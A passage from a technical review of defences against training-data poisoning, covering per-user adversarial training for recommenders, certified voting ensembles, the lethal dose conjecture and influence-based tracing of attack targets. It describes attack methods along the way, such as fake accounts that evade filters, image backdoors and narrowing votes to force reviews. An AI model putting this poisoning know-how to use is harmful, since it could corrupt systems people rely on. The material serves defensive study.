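Here $\Theta$ stands for all the user and item vectors, $L$ is the ordinary training loss, and $\Delta$ is the shift, or *perturbation*. The number $\epsilon$ limits the size of the perturbation, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. In practice, APR finds the perturbation by taking a step of length $\epsilon$ along the gradient. The system learns to make good recommendations with and without the perturbation, and the defender doesn't need to know which accounts are fake.

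APR uses the same perturbation size $\epsilon$ for every user. *Improving the Shortest Plank* argues against this because an attack reaches only a minority of users, and it illustrates the problem with two users, one exposed to the attack and one unaffected by it. Perturbations of size 0.2 preserved the unaffected user's recommendations but gave the exposed user too little protection. Perturbations of size 0.7 protected the exposed user but made the unaffected user's recommendations worse.

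### Well-fitted users are more exposed

To see who was exposed, the researchers poisoned Gowalla, a dataset of places where people had checked in. They trained recommenders on it for 300 epochs, and every 30 epochs they checked each user's top 50 recommendations for items the attack was promoting. Most users had none at any of the ten checks, and almost nobody had one at all ten. Most of those the attack reached moved in and out of the affected group several times, so a list of exposed users drawn up at the start would soon be out of date.

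The researchers then compared the attack's success with each user's training loss, which is low when the model fits that user's history well. Users with a low loss were more likely to have a promoted item in their recommendations.

Xu and colleagues found the opposite for images on CIFAR-10, where the photographs that a clean model classified most steadily were the hardest to poison. The results probably differ because poisoning an image classifier means overturning a prediction, which is harder when the prediction is steady, while an attacker promoting an item needs only one of 50 places and can leave the user's real favourites in the rest.

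The promoted item gets its place in a user's recommendations through a chain of associations. The user has some items in common with a fake account, and the fake account has also interacted with the promoted item. A model that fits the user closely is more likely to learn this chain. In one example, a well-fitted user's vector had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the promoted item's vector, compared with 0.53 for a poorly fitted user (1 would mean that the vectors pointed in the same direction).

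The two measurements also differ in that EPA comes from training on clean data and covers images outside the training set, whereas the recommender's loss comes from poisoned training and covers the user's own history. People with mainstream tastes may be easier to fit, and they have more in common with fake accounts that imitate popular tastes, which could also explain part of the pattern. The published charts of loss and attack success, which cover one model on Gowalla, can't separate these explanations.

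A defender therefore can't assume the signal points the right way, especially since EPA itself mostly pointed the wrong way in the newer tests on Tiny ImageNet. One way to check is to add fake accounts to a copy of the data, train a recommender on it, and see whose recommendations change.

### Varying the perturbation by user

Vulnerability-aware adversarial training (VAT), the method that *Improving the Shortest Plank* proposes, keeps APR's loss but gives each user a separate limit. The perturbation for user $u$ can be no larger than $\rho\, g(L_u)$, where $\rho$ is the same for everyone, $L_u$ is the user's current loss, and $g$ is meant to be larger for more exposed users:

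$$g(L_u) = \sigma\left(\left(\frac{L_u - \bar{L}}{\bar{L}}\right)^{-1}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $\bar{L}$ is the average loss over all users, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because $L_u$ changes during training, the limits change too.

As printed, this formula does the reverse of what the researchers intend. A user with half the average loss should get a large perturbation but gets a small one:

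| User's loss | Fraction in brackets | $g$ as printed | $g$ if the fraction is multiplied by −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the average | −0.5 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| 10% below average | −0.1 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| 10% above average | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Twice the average | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The printed version also jumps at the average, from almost no perturbation for a user just below it to almost the maximum for a user just above it.

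The exponent of −1 may be a slip for multiplication by −1, which would produce the values in the last column and match the stated aim. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024), by several of the same researchers, supports this guess because it uses the same expression with a different measure of the user and no exponent. Anyone who wants to use VAT should check the printed formula against the released code first.

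### How well VAT worked

The researchers tested VAT on three datasets: Gowalla, Yelp2018 (businesses) and MIND (news reading). They used two recommenders, matrix factorisation and LightGCN, which also draws on links between users and items. The attacker had a budget of 1%, or roughly 300 fake accounts on Gowalla, and promoted five obscure items that appeared in almost no user's top 50 before the attack.

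None of the four attacks used inside knowledge of the victim's model. In the Random attack, fake users interact with the promoted items and a random selection of others. The Bandwagon attack replaces the random items with popular ones. The DP and Rev attacks use optimisation to calculate the fake users' histories. Rev needed too much memory to run on MIND, which left 22 combinations of dataset, recommender and attack.

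The table gives the share of users whose top 50 contained a promoted item, averaged over the five items:

| Dataset and recommender | Attack | No defence | APR | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla, matrix factorisation | Random | 0.148% | 0.201% | 0.121% |
| Gowalla, matrix factorisation | Bandwagon | 0.120% | 0.184% | 0.101% |
| Gowalla, matrix factorisation | DP | 0.201% | 0.034% | 0.028% |
| Gowalla, matrix factorisation | Rev | 0.246% | 0.261% | 0.103% |
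| Yelp2018, LightGCN | Rev | 1.761% | 1.139% | 0.927% |
| MIND, matrix factorisation | DP | 0.023% | 0.008% | 0.002% |

VAT lowered the attack's success in all 22 combinations and did better than every other defence in 20 of them. On average, it reduced success by 21.53% compared with the best other defence in each combination. This average counts the two combinations where another defence did better as zero. Including VAT's shortfall in those two lowers the average to about 18%.

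These percentages describe small numbers of people. On Gowalla, which has 29,858 users, the Rev attack got each promoted item into about 73 people's recommendations without a defence and about 31 with VAT. The largest percentage improvement, 75%, was against the DP attack on MIND, where about 11 of 141,920 users were affected with APR and about three with VAT. Some differences were well within the variation between runs. Against the Random attack on Gowalla with LightGCN, VAT's rate was 0.089% and APR's was 0.090%, each with a standard deviation of about 0.05 percentage points. VAT's advantage is more convincing against Rev on Gowalla, where APR gave no protection.

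The tests also included filters, and the results for one of them, GraphRfi, show the risk of preparing for a particular attack. GraphRfi learns to recognise fake accounts from examples, which in these tests came from the Random attack. On Gowalla with LightGCN, it reduced that attack's success from 0.234% to 0.099%. But the Bandwagon attack's success was higher with the filter (0.710%) than without it (0.639%).

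VAT improved the recommendations. On clean Gowalla data, a score for how well the top 20 recommendations matched places the user had visited rose from 11.4% with plain matrix factorisation to 13.4% with VAT. The average improvement over the three datasets, with and without attacks, was 12.36%. APR reached 13.1% on Gowalla, so most of the gain there came from adversarial training in general. Using one perturbation size for everyone, as APR does, therefore didn't damage recommendations on average, although the example of the two users might suggest it would. In Peri and colleagues' tests on images, by contrast, adversarial training lowered accuracy.

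The researchers also adapted the DP attack to the defence. On Gowalla with matrix factorisation, this raised the attack's success against VAT from 0.028% to 0.033%, compared with 0.049% against the best of the other defences. VAT withstood this attack well, but the researchers could not do the same with Rev, which is stronger than DP when no defence is used.

### Adjusting protection by tolerance

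VAT's results don't prove that it works by finding exposed users. Zhang and colleagues' method, PamaCF, also varies the perturbation by user, but it gives larger perturbations to users with longer vectors, regardless of their loss.

For a simplified recommender with one item, Zhang and colleagues prove that adversarial training reduces errors more as the perturbation grows, up to a limit that depends partly on the length of the user's vector. They argue that users with longer vectors can also tolerate larger perturbations in ordinary recommenders that use the same kind of multiplication. A perturbation of length 0.5 can turn a vector of length 1 by up to 30 degrees, but a vector of length 2 by only about 14 degrees, so the longer vector keeps more of its original meaning.

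Zhang and colleagues did not compare PamaCF with VAT, but they used the same datasets and attacks, and most of the results for undefended matrix factorisation and APR are the same in both papers. On the four Gowalla tests in the table, PamaCF's rates were 0.070%, 0.064%, 0.021% and 0.079%, all lower than VAT's. PamaCF was at least as good as VAT in all 11 tests with matrix factorisation. The PamaCF paper gives its average improvement over the best earlier defence as 44.92% in one place and 49.92% in another, and the rates for those 11 tests give about 49%. VAT's average improvement on the same tests was no more than 25%.

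If a method that ignores estimated exposure does better, much of VAT's benefit may come from fitting each user's perturbation to their vector. A direct test would randomly reassign VAT's perturbation sizes among users. If the protection stayed the same, the exposure score would not be contributing to it.

PamaCF did less well in a later test by another group. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) developed SharpAP, an attack that prepares fake accounts to work on recommenders the attacker hasn't seen. They tested three existing attacks with and without SharpAP, using two recommenders and MovieLens-1M, a dataset of film ratings. PamaCF reduced how often the promoted films appeared in the top ten by 3% to 19%. Those figures understate its effect on the attack, because the films appeared in some people's recommendations even without poisoning.

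More worryingly, in five of the six pairings of attack and recommender, the SharpAP version succeeded more often against PamaCF than the original attack did against no defence. In all 12 tests, PamaCF still did better than a filter that removes suspected fake users. Xie and colleagues also found that fake users from one of the original attacks formed tight clusters, whereas SharpAP's were scattered among the real users, which makes them harder for a filter to pick out.

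### Replacing the data of the most exposed users

*Robust Recommendation Adversarial Training Based on Self-Purification Data Sanitization* (Long, Chen and Chen, 2026) argues that VAT limits its own protection. A large perturbation raises an exposed user's loss, which makes the user look less exposed, so the next perturbation is smaller. The paper's method, SPD, keeps VAT's perturbations and adds a step after each epoch. This step takes the 1% of users with the highest exposure scores and replaces their histories with items the model confidently predicts they would like.

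SPD reduced attack success by an average of 64.38% compared with VAT. On Gowalla with LightGCN, the Rev attack's success rate was 0.456% with VAT and 0.026% with SPD. VAT's protection weakened considerably as the share of fake accounts rose from 1% to 3%, while SPD's protection changed much less.

Why this works is unclear. In this kind of attack, the poison is in the fake accounts and real users' histories are genuine, yet Long and colleagues describe the replaced data as likely to be poisoned. The 1% may include some fake accounts, in which case SPD overwrites part of the poison. But if most of the 1% are real people, the system is discarding their actual choices.

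Replacement can also do serious harm if the model already recommends the promoted item, because it can add that item to users' histories as if they had chosen it. When Long and colleagues used replacement without the perturbations, the Random attack on Gowalla succeeded 1.643% of the time, about 11 times the rate with no defence.

SPD loses some recommendation quality compared with VAT. On clean Gowalla data, its top-20 score was 12.8%, below VAT's 13.4% but above the 11.4% of plain matrix factorisation. On clean Yelp2018 data, the scores Long and colleagues report for SPD match VAT's previously published scores to three decimal places, including the standard deviations. Separate experiments are very unlikely to produce such a match, so the Gowalla figures are a safer guide to SPD's effect on recommendation quality.

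### Varying protection by training image

Researchers have also adjusted adversarial training for individual examples in image classification. *Vulnerable Data-Aware Adversarial Training* scores each training image by its distance from the decision boundary and treats more distant images as less important. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) limits the distortion of each image based on how confident the model is about it relative to the rest of the batch. Both methods were designed for attackers who alter inputs after training, not for poisoned training data. Varying the distortion by image might still reduce the accuracy lost when adversarial training is used against poisoning.

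## Guaranteeing single predictions, or withholding them

Filtering and adversarial training lower the success rates of known attacks, but a new attack might get past them. A certificate guarantees that a prediction will withstand any poison up to a stated amount, however the attacker designs it. If the certificate for an important prediction covers too few changes to the training data, the defender can withhold the prediction and ask a person to decide.

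### Voting across separate parts of the data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain certificates by letting each training example influence only one of many models:

1. Split the training data into $k$ parts that don't overlap. A hash function, which is a fixed calculation on the example itself, determines where each example goes. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by $k$ and use the remainder.
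2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Give a new input to all $k$ models and return the label with the most votes. If two labels tie, return the one that comes first in a fixed order.

The hash must depend only on the example. If the defender assigned examples by their position in a file, inserting one at the top could move all the others into different parts and change every model. Training must also produce the same model whenever a part contains the same examples, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed.

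Inserting or deleting one example therefore changes one part, one model and at most one vote. At worst, this vote moves from the winning label to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two.

Suppose 50 models vote on a photograph, with 31 votes for "plane", 14 for "bird" and five for other labels. After eight changes, the worst possible count is 23 to 22, and "plane" still wins. A ninth change could make it 22 to 23. The certificate is therefore eight. In general, it is

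$$\bar{\rho}(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}\{c' < c\}\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of votes for the winning label $c$, and $n_{c'}$ is the number for another label $c'$. The term $\mathbb{1}\{c' < c\}$ is 1 if $c'$ comes before $c$ in the fixed order and 0 otherwise, and the outer brackets mean rounding down.

The tie rule matters only when the lead is an even number. If the vote were 31 to 15 for "plane", eight changes could produce a tie at 23. The certificate would still be eight if "plane" came before "bird" in the order, but only seven if "bird" came first.

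Replacing an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. Altering an image may change its pixel total, in which case one part loses the original and another gains the altered copy. A certificate of eight therefore covers eight inserted images but only four altered ones. Gradient matching alters existing images, so an attack with 500 poisons on CIFAR-10 counts as 1,000 changes.

### The price in accuracy

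Even a unanimous vote can't certify more than $k/2$ changes. Larger certificates require more parts, and each model then has less data to learn from. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, measured this on CIFAR-10. Their *certified fraction* is the share of test images that the ensemble classifies correctly and certifies against a given number of insertions or deletions:

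| Changes covered | 50 parts | 250 parts |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary accuracy) | 70.2% | 55.8% |
| 10 | 46.4% | 44.3% |
| 20 | 19.4% | 34.0% |
| 50 | 0% | 13.6% |

Han and colleagues' undefended network reached about 95% on the same images. Some of the gap comes from that network's newer design, but most of it probably comes from the defended models having too little training data. With the data split into 250 parts, each model trains on about 200 images and alone classifies only 35% of the test images correctly.

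These certificates cover far less poison than the attacks in earlier experiments used. To certify a prediction against insertions equal to 1% of the training set, a defender needs at least twice as many parts as inserted examples, so each part holds at most 50 examples, however large the training set is. On CIFAR-10 this means 1,000 parts. Levine and Feizi tried that number, and accuracy fell to 44.5%.

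A certificate is more useful after filtering. Suppose a filter such as SAGE leaves 20 poisons in the training set. This set differs from the same set without the poisons by 20 insertions, so a certificate of 20 proves that removing them would not change the prediction. If filtering has little effect on the votes, about a third of CIFAR-10 images would be both correctly classified and certified to 20 insertions with 250 parts.

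The loss of accuracy depends heavily on how hard the task is. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi split the training data into 3,000 parts of about 20 images each. A single model was right only half the time, but the ensemble was right 93.4% of the time, and half of the test images had a correct prediction with a certificate of at least 509.

The guarantee also depends on what the attacker can change. If the attacker can alter labels but not images, every model can safely learn features from all the images and needs only the labels from its own part. With 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi kept 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way and certified half of the test images against 392 changed labels. This version does not protect against clean-label attacks.

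In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) tried the original method on a much larger problem, using 1.28 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. To save computing time, they made each network narrower as the number of parts grew.

| Parts | Most changes a certificate could cover | Accuracy | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 images |
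|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary network) | 0 | 52.5% | 5.3 hours | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 1 | 35.9% | 3.7 hours | 27 seconds |
| 7 | 3 | 26.0% | 3.0 hours | 45 seconds |
| 16 | 8 | 18.3% | 2.9 hours | 78 seconds |

The main obstacle was the loss of accuracy. The ensembles took less time to train than the single network, but using three parts lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points. Even a unanimous vote of three couldn't certify a prediction against one altered image, because altering an image counts as two changes.

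Accuracy fell less when the task was less exact. When an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the top 100, accuracy fell from 97.0% with one network to 83.2% with 16 parts. A defender who only needs to tell vehicles from animals may therefore be able to use more parts than one who needs to identify the exact model of car.

Wang and Feizi suggest a low-compute way to choose the number of parts. The defender trains single models on small fractions of the data, finds how many examples a model needs for acceptable accuracy, and divides the size of the training set by that number. The estimate is slightly pessimistic, because the ensemble usually does better than its members. With 16 parts, for instance, one model was right 10.9% of the time and the ensemble 18.3%.

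### Letting the parts overlap

The basic certificate assumes that every poison takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up. But if the affected model already votes for the runner-up, the attacker gains nothing from poisoning it. *Finite Aggregation*, which Wang and colleagues propose, takes account of this:

1. Split the data into $k \times d$ small parts.
2. Copy each part into $d$ different training sets, so that each training set contains $d$ parts.
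3. Train a model on each of the $k \times d$ training sets and take the majority vote.

Each model still trains on $1/k$ of the data, and each example still influences $1/k$ of the models. But each example now influences a known group of $d$ models, and the defender can check how they vote.

With $k = 50$ and $d = 32$, there are 1,600 models. If 20 of the 32 models that a poison can reach vote for "plane", eight for "bird" and four for something else, turning all 32 votes into "bird" would cut the lead of "plane" over "bird" by $20 \times 2 + 4 = 44$ votes. The basic certificate would assume a cut of 64. To certify the prediction against ten poisons, the defender adds up the ten largest possible cuts and checks that "plane" would still win.

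With these settings, the share of CIFAR-10 images certified against ten changes rose from 46.4% to 50.3%, and ordinary accuracy stayed at about 70%. At 20 changes, the share rose only from 19.4% to 19.9%. The gain, four percentage points at best, requires much more computing. At the 1.5 minutes per model that Levine and Feizi report, training would take about 40 hours on one graphics card, compared with 75 minutes for 50 models.

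### Using the vote to withhold predictions

A defender can also use the certificates to rank samples. With 50 models, a photograph with a vote of 44 to 3 has a certificate of 20, while one with a vote of 21 to 19 has a certificate of at most one. A defender who expects up to ten inserted examples could accept the first prediction automatically and send the second for review, along with the plane prediction that won by 31 votes to 14.

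Unlike EPA, this ranking doesn't require clean training data. A certificate covers removing examples as well as adding them, so if a prediction has a certificate of eight and the attacker has already inserted eight examples or fewer, removing them would not change the prediction. The defender therefore doesn't need to know whether the data is clean, only how much of it an attacker could have changed.

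Training the models on separate data matters because models trained on the same poisoned data can all make the same mistake. Xu and colleagues suggest checking whether several models disagree about a sample. In their own tests on planes, however, gradient matching often fooled all eight networks, so a defender comparing them would have seen them all agree on the wrong label.

An attacker can exploit a system that withholds predictions by narrowing a vote without changing the winner. Four inserted examples could turn a vote of 31 to 14 into 27 to 18 and halve the certificate. A loan applicant who wants approval gains little from this, but someone who wants to delay a rival's application could use it to force a review.

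The rule can also require many reviews. With 50 parts and a threshold of ten changes, up to 54% of CIFAR-10 images would need review, which is a strong reason to apply the rule only to the protected set. The actual share would be lower because the ensemble also certifies some wrong predictions.

Certified fractions assume that the attacker can use the whole poison budget against any one image, which is the right assumption for targeted poisoning. The limit on how many images one attack can flip at once is more reassuring. For 50 parts and a single insertion or deletion, Wang and colleagues found a certified fraction of 67.9%, but accuracy across the whole test set could not fall below 68.8%.

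### Exposed, or only uncertified

A missing certificate doesn't prove that an attack would work. The certificate assumes that one poison is enough to change a model's vote, but real poisons are often less effective. Wang and Feizi planted a backdoor by adding a black square to some ImageNet training images and changing their labels. With 32 such images, the backdoor worked 70% of the time on a single network and 23% on an ensemble with 16 parts. A certificate for that ensemble could have covered at most four altered images.

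They attribute this to what they call *poisoning overfitting*. Their backdoor worked less well on a small training set than on a large one, even at the same percentage of poison. Splitting the data into 16 parts leaves each model with about two of the 32 poisons, which is often too few for the backdoor to work. This extra protection is not guaranteed, and it shrank as the attacker added more poison. With 128 poisons, the backdoor worked 84% of the time on the ensemble and 95% on the single network.

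Proving that a sample is exposed requires finding an attack that works. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) look for an attack and a certificate at the same time. They write one optimisation problem that covers which examples the attacker changes, how each training step updates the weights, and what the final model predicts. Any solution the solver finds is a working attack, and any bound it proves limits what any attack could achieve. When the best attack found matches the bound, the defender knows the exact worst case.

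RobustRange, the tool for counting label changes, also uses mixed-integer programming, but it assumes that the model will fit every training label. Sosnin and colleagues avoid that assumption by including the training steps in their program. They also certify an ordinary model, so the defender doesn't have to replace it with an ensemble.

Their method currently works only on very small problems. The experiments used models with a single linear layer and training sets of 80 to 320 examples. On an artificial dataset of 100 points, the solver could prove the worst case within an hour only if the attacker changed fewer than six labels. With more changes, it still gave a valid certificate, but possibly not the best one. The experiments measured overall accuracy and training loss, though the researchers explain how to adapt the problem to a single target. The results hold for only one random seed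 and one order of the training data.

### Counting how much each image changed

Deep Partition Aggregation treats a barely altered image the same as a completely new one. But in a clean-label attack, the attacker has to keep the changes small. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) let the defender limit both the number of altered images and the size of each alteration.

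Rose and Oprea train thousands of models, each on a small random sample of the training data, called a *bag*, with random noise added to the images. The noise partly hides the attacker's changes. They then calculate how far the attacker can shift the distribution of noisy bags, using several *f-divergences*, which measure how much two probability distributions differ. This limits how far the attacker can shift the models' vote.

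Suppose the attacker has altered 1% of the images, each by a distance of at most 1, and each model learns from a bag of 50. About 39.5% of the bags then contain at least one altered image. Without noise, the defender has to assume that the attacker controls all those votes, so the winning label must lead by more than 79 percentage points. If the defender adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, a bag with $s$ altered images can shift the vote by at most $2\Phi(\sqrt{s}) - 1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This limit is 68% for one altered image and 84% for two. Averaged over all the bags, the largest possible shift is 28.5 percentage points, so a lead of more than 57 points is enough. Rose and Oprea's full method uses tighter measures.

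The noise also makes the models less accurate, so it helps only when the alterations are small. On MNIST, limiting each alteration to a distance of 1 gave much larger certificates than assuming no limit, but the advantage nearly vanished at a distance of 2. Also adding noise to the labels improved on plain bagging only in two-class tasks.

Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Their certificates cover altered examples but not inserted or deleted ones. The certificates are probabilistic, with a confidence level of 99.9%, because the defender estimates the vote from a random sample of possible bags. Wang and colleagues object to earlier certificates of this kind because the error rate applies to a fixed number of test inputs. As a deployed model receives more inputs, the chance that at least one certificate is wrong grows. This matters much less for a small,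 fixed protected set.

### The lethal dose conjecture

For difficult inputs, all these methods protect against only small amounts of poison, and this may be unavoidable. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed the limit that Suya and colleagues describe, which is roughly $N/n$ poisons, where $N$ is the size of the training set and $n$ is the number of clean examples needed to classify the input.

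The formal version defines $n$ separately for each input, as the smallest number of clean examples from which any reasonable learning method would predict the input's most likely label with some fixed probability. An attacker who knows the distribution of clean data and can insert and remove about $N/n$ examples can make the prediction no better than a random guess.

If the attacker has corrupted one in every $n$ examples, a random sample of $n$ will contain one poisoned example on average. The learner needs $n$ clean examples to get the answer right, but it can't rely on drawing them.

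Deep Partition Aggregation comes close to this limit if its models learn as efficiently as possible. Suppose a defender has 100,000 photographs of traffic signs, and a model needs 500 of them to recognise an ordinary stop sign and 10,000 to recognise one covered in snow. With just enough data, 80% of models label a sign correctly and 10% choose the same wrong label. For the ordinary sign, the defender can train 200 models, and a vote of 160 to 20 certifies the prediction against about 70 changes. For the snowy sign, the defender can train only ten models, and a vote of eight to one certifies the prediction against three changes.

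The defender also has to use the same number of parts for both signs, unless they train two ensembles. With 200 parts, the models would learn too little about snowy signs to agree, but with ten, no certificate could cover more than five changes. A protected set of unusual inputs may therefore justify a separate ensemble with fewer, larger parts.

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture in three simplified settings:

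- **One input per class.** There are $k$ inputs, each with its own label. A learner needs on the order of $k$ clean examples, and an attacker needs to change on the order of $N/k$.
- **Pure memorisation.** There are $m$ inputs whose labels have nothing to do with one another. The two numbers are then on the order of $m$ and $N/m$.
- **Gaussian classes.** The examples of each class form a round cloud. If an input is almost as close to the second-nearest cloud's centre as to the nearest one's, it takes a lot of clean data to classify and very little poison to flip.

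The Gaussian case supports the idea that inputs near a class boundary are exposed. None of the three covers neural networks trained on photographs, and the conjecture doesn't specify the constant that multiplies $N/n$, so a defender can't use the conjecture to calculate the safe number of poisons for a particular image.

It does suggest that using models that need less data is a practical way to improve certificates. When Wang and colleagues used stronger data augmentation on CIFAR-10, models reached the same accuracy with half as many images. The data could then be split into twice as many parts, which roughly doubled the number of changes the ensemble could withstand. On German traffic signs, that number more than tripled. Certified accuracy stayed similar in both cases.

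They also tested an ensemble of models that can abstain. Each model returned the most common label among training images within a set distance of the new image. If there were none, it abstained, so models with no relevant data didn't add random votes. On CIFAR-10, this ensemble was about as robust as an earlier nearest-neighbour defence, which had withstood far more poison than Deep Partition Aggregation when low accuracy was acceptable.

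### How much error an attacker can force

The conjecture is about single inputs, but there are also proofs about average error. Gao and colleagues built on Levine and Feizi's method to prove a result for poison that grows more slowly than the training set. As the data grows, the defender can split it into more parts and also make each part larger, so the votes outnumber the poisoned samples and each model still becomes more accurate. If the poison remains a fixed share of the data, the parts can't keep growing.

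Gao and colleagues also found in experiments that more accurate methods, such as convolutional networks, could be more vulnerable to targeted poisoning than simpler ones. They suggest that an attacker can more easily cause an error on a single input when a model memorises its data. Dropout and L2 regularisation, two common ways of discouraging memorisation, did not reduce this vulnerability.

Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, calculated how much error is unavoidable when the attacker can replace a fixed share $\eta$ of the training set. If some rule in the class of models under consideration is always right, the best achievable error on the hardest data is

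$$\varepsilon = \Theta(d \cdot \eta)$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "proportional to, up to constant factors", and $d$ is the *VC dimension*, which measures how flexible the class is by the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. A cut-off on one credit score has a VC dimension of 1. A linear classifier with 768 features and a constant has one of 769, so in the worst case the same share of poison could do several hundred times as much damage.

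If no rule in the class is always right, the best possible error also depends on $\text{OPT}$, the error of the best rule without poisoning. Hanneke and colleagues give a method whose error is at most a constant times $\text{OPT}$, plus a term proportional to $d \cdot \eta$. They also prove that, on some problems, an attacker can force any deterministic learner to make at least twice as many errors as the best rule.

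Their method also certifies most of its predictions against about $\eta N$ replaced examples. But like the certificates for voting ensembles, these guarantee only that a prediction won't change.

### Stable or correct

A stable prediction can be wrong. A spam filter that never blocks anything is stable, because no amount of poison affects it, but it lets all spam through. Similarly, if nearly all the models in an ensemble mistake a plane for a bird, the plane gets a large certificate for the wrong label. A defender who accepts every prediction with a large certificate will accept these mistakes too.

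Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, offer a guarantee of correctness instead. Their learner returns a label $y$ and a corruption level $\eta$. The label is certain to be correct if two conditions hold:

- The true rule belongs to a class of rules that the defender has specified in advance.
- The attacker has corrupted no more than a share $\eta$ of the training data.

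The true rule makes no mistakes on the clean data, so it can be wrong only on the corrupted examples. It must therefore be one of the rules that disagree with at most a share $\eta$ of the training set. If all of these rules give the input the same label, that label must be correct, even if the learner can't identify the true rule.

The bank with eight past applicants rejected scores of 1 to 4 and approved scores of 6 to 9. Suppose the true rule is to approve everyone above some cut-off. As before, any cut-off that approves a new applicant with a score of 2.5 disagrees with at least two of the eight records. "Reject" is therefore certain to be correct if the attacker has corrupted at most one record. If they may have corrupted two, the true cut-off could be 2.4, and the bank can't be sure.

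Cut-offs of 4.5 and 5.5 both fit all eight records but give different answers for an applicant with a score of 5. The learner can't guarantee either answer, even if the data is clean, so it abstains by returning a negative corruption level.

Balcan and colleagues proved that their learner is as confident as any learner with this guarantee can be. An attacker can't make it give a wrong answer with a guarantee that covers the attack, but can make it abstain on a chosen input. They also consider the case where no rule in the class is always right. The learner can then be wrong about an input only if every low-error rule in the class is wrong too.

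The guarantee becomes useless when the class is very flexible, because the learner would have to abstain almost every time. A large neural network can fit almost any set of labels, so networks that fit the training data perfectly can give different predictions for nearly any new input.

Blum and Saless (2025), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, address this by asking how complicated the true rule would have to be for the prediction to be wrong. The defender chooses a measure of complexity and a number of poisons, $b$. The learner returns a label and two levels:

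- $c_{low}$ is the complexity of a rule that gives this label and disagrees with at most $b$ training examples.
- $c_{high}$ is the complexity of the simplest rule that gives a different label and disagrees with at most $b$.

If the attacker added at most $b$ examples and the true rule is simpler than $c_{high}$, the label is correct. If $c_{high}$ is no greater than $c_{low}$, an equally simple rule supports another answer, so the learner abstains.

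The bank could allow any rule and measure complexity by how often the decision switches between "reject" and "approve" as the score rises. With one possible poison, the simplest rule that rejects the applicant with a score of 2.5 has one switch. A rule that approves this applicant and disagrees with at most one record needs three switches, because it must reject the lowest scores, approve those around 2.5, reject again and then approve the highest scores. If the bank thinks it absurd to approve someone with a score of 2.5 while rejecting someone with a score of 4, it can trust the rejection. With two possible poisons, one switch is enough for either answer, so the learner abstains.

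Complexity can also depend on the input. If approved applicants closely surround a new one, any rule that rejects the new applicant must have a boundary very close by. Blum and Saless therefore suggest treating a rule as more complex when its boundary passes nearer to the input. The guarantee depends on how well the defender judges which rules are too complex, and this is much harder to judge for photographs than for credit scores.

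Both learners can also be slow, because in general they solve a new training problem for every input. Blum and Saless found faster methods for certain cases, including some that update an earlier solution. Repeated training is infeasible for a service that answers millions of queries with a large model, but it may be practical for a small model and a short list of protected inputs.

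## Finding the target of an attack and removing the data behind it

Certificates and reviews protect a prediction whether or not anyone has attacked it, but a defender can also look for signs that an attack has already succeeded. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, reason that an attacker who can add only a few examples needs each to have an outsized effect on the target. An ordinary prediction gets weak support from many training examples and strong support from very few, so a target should stand out because an unusually large number of examples strongly support its label.

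The defender needs the training data and saved copies of the model from different stages of training, but no clean reference data or knowledge of the attack method. Once they find the target, they can trace its label back to the poisoned samples and remove them. The target may also help identify the attacker. If someone has poisoned a bank's data to get one loan approved, the applicant is an obvious suspect, and the bank can correct that decision by hand while it investigates.

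### Measuring influence

*Influence* is an estimate of how much one training example contributed to one prediction. The direct way to measure it is to remove the example, retrain the model and see how the prediction changes. Doing this for every training example in CIFAR-10 would mean training 50,000 networks. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes *influence functions*, a method from robust statistics that needs less computation. They estimate how the final weights, and so the prediction, would change if one example counted very slightly more in training. The calculation assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which deep networks don't have, and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* cites evidence that the estimates can be inaccurate for these networks.

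Another method, TracIn, follows the training run. Each training step changes the weights, which raises or lowers the loss on the test sample, and TracIn credits the change to the examples used in that step. Hammoudeh and Lowd build on a version called TracInCP, which compares every training example with the test sample at a series of saved checkpoints:

$$I(z_i, z_t) = \sum_{s} \frac{\eta_s}{b} \left\langle g_i^{(s)},\, g_t^{(s)} \right\rangle$$

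Here $s$ runs over the checkpoints, $\eta_s$ is the learning rate, and $b$ is the number of examples in each training step. The gradient $g_i^{(s)}$ comes from training example $i$, and $g_t^{(s)}$ comes from the test sample with the label the finished model gives it. The influence is positive if learning the training example also makes the model favour that label. The defender doesn't need to know the test sample's correct label.

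### Why ordinary estimates overlook poison

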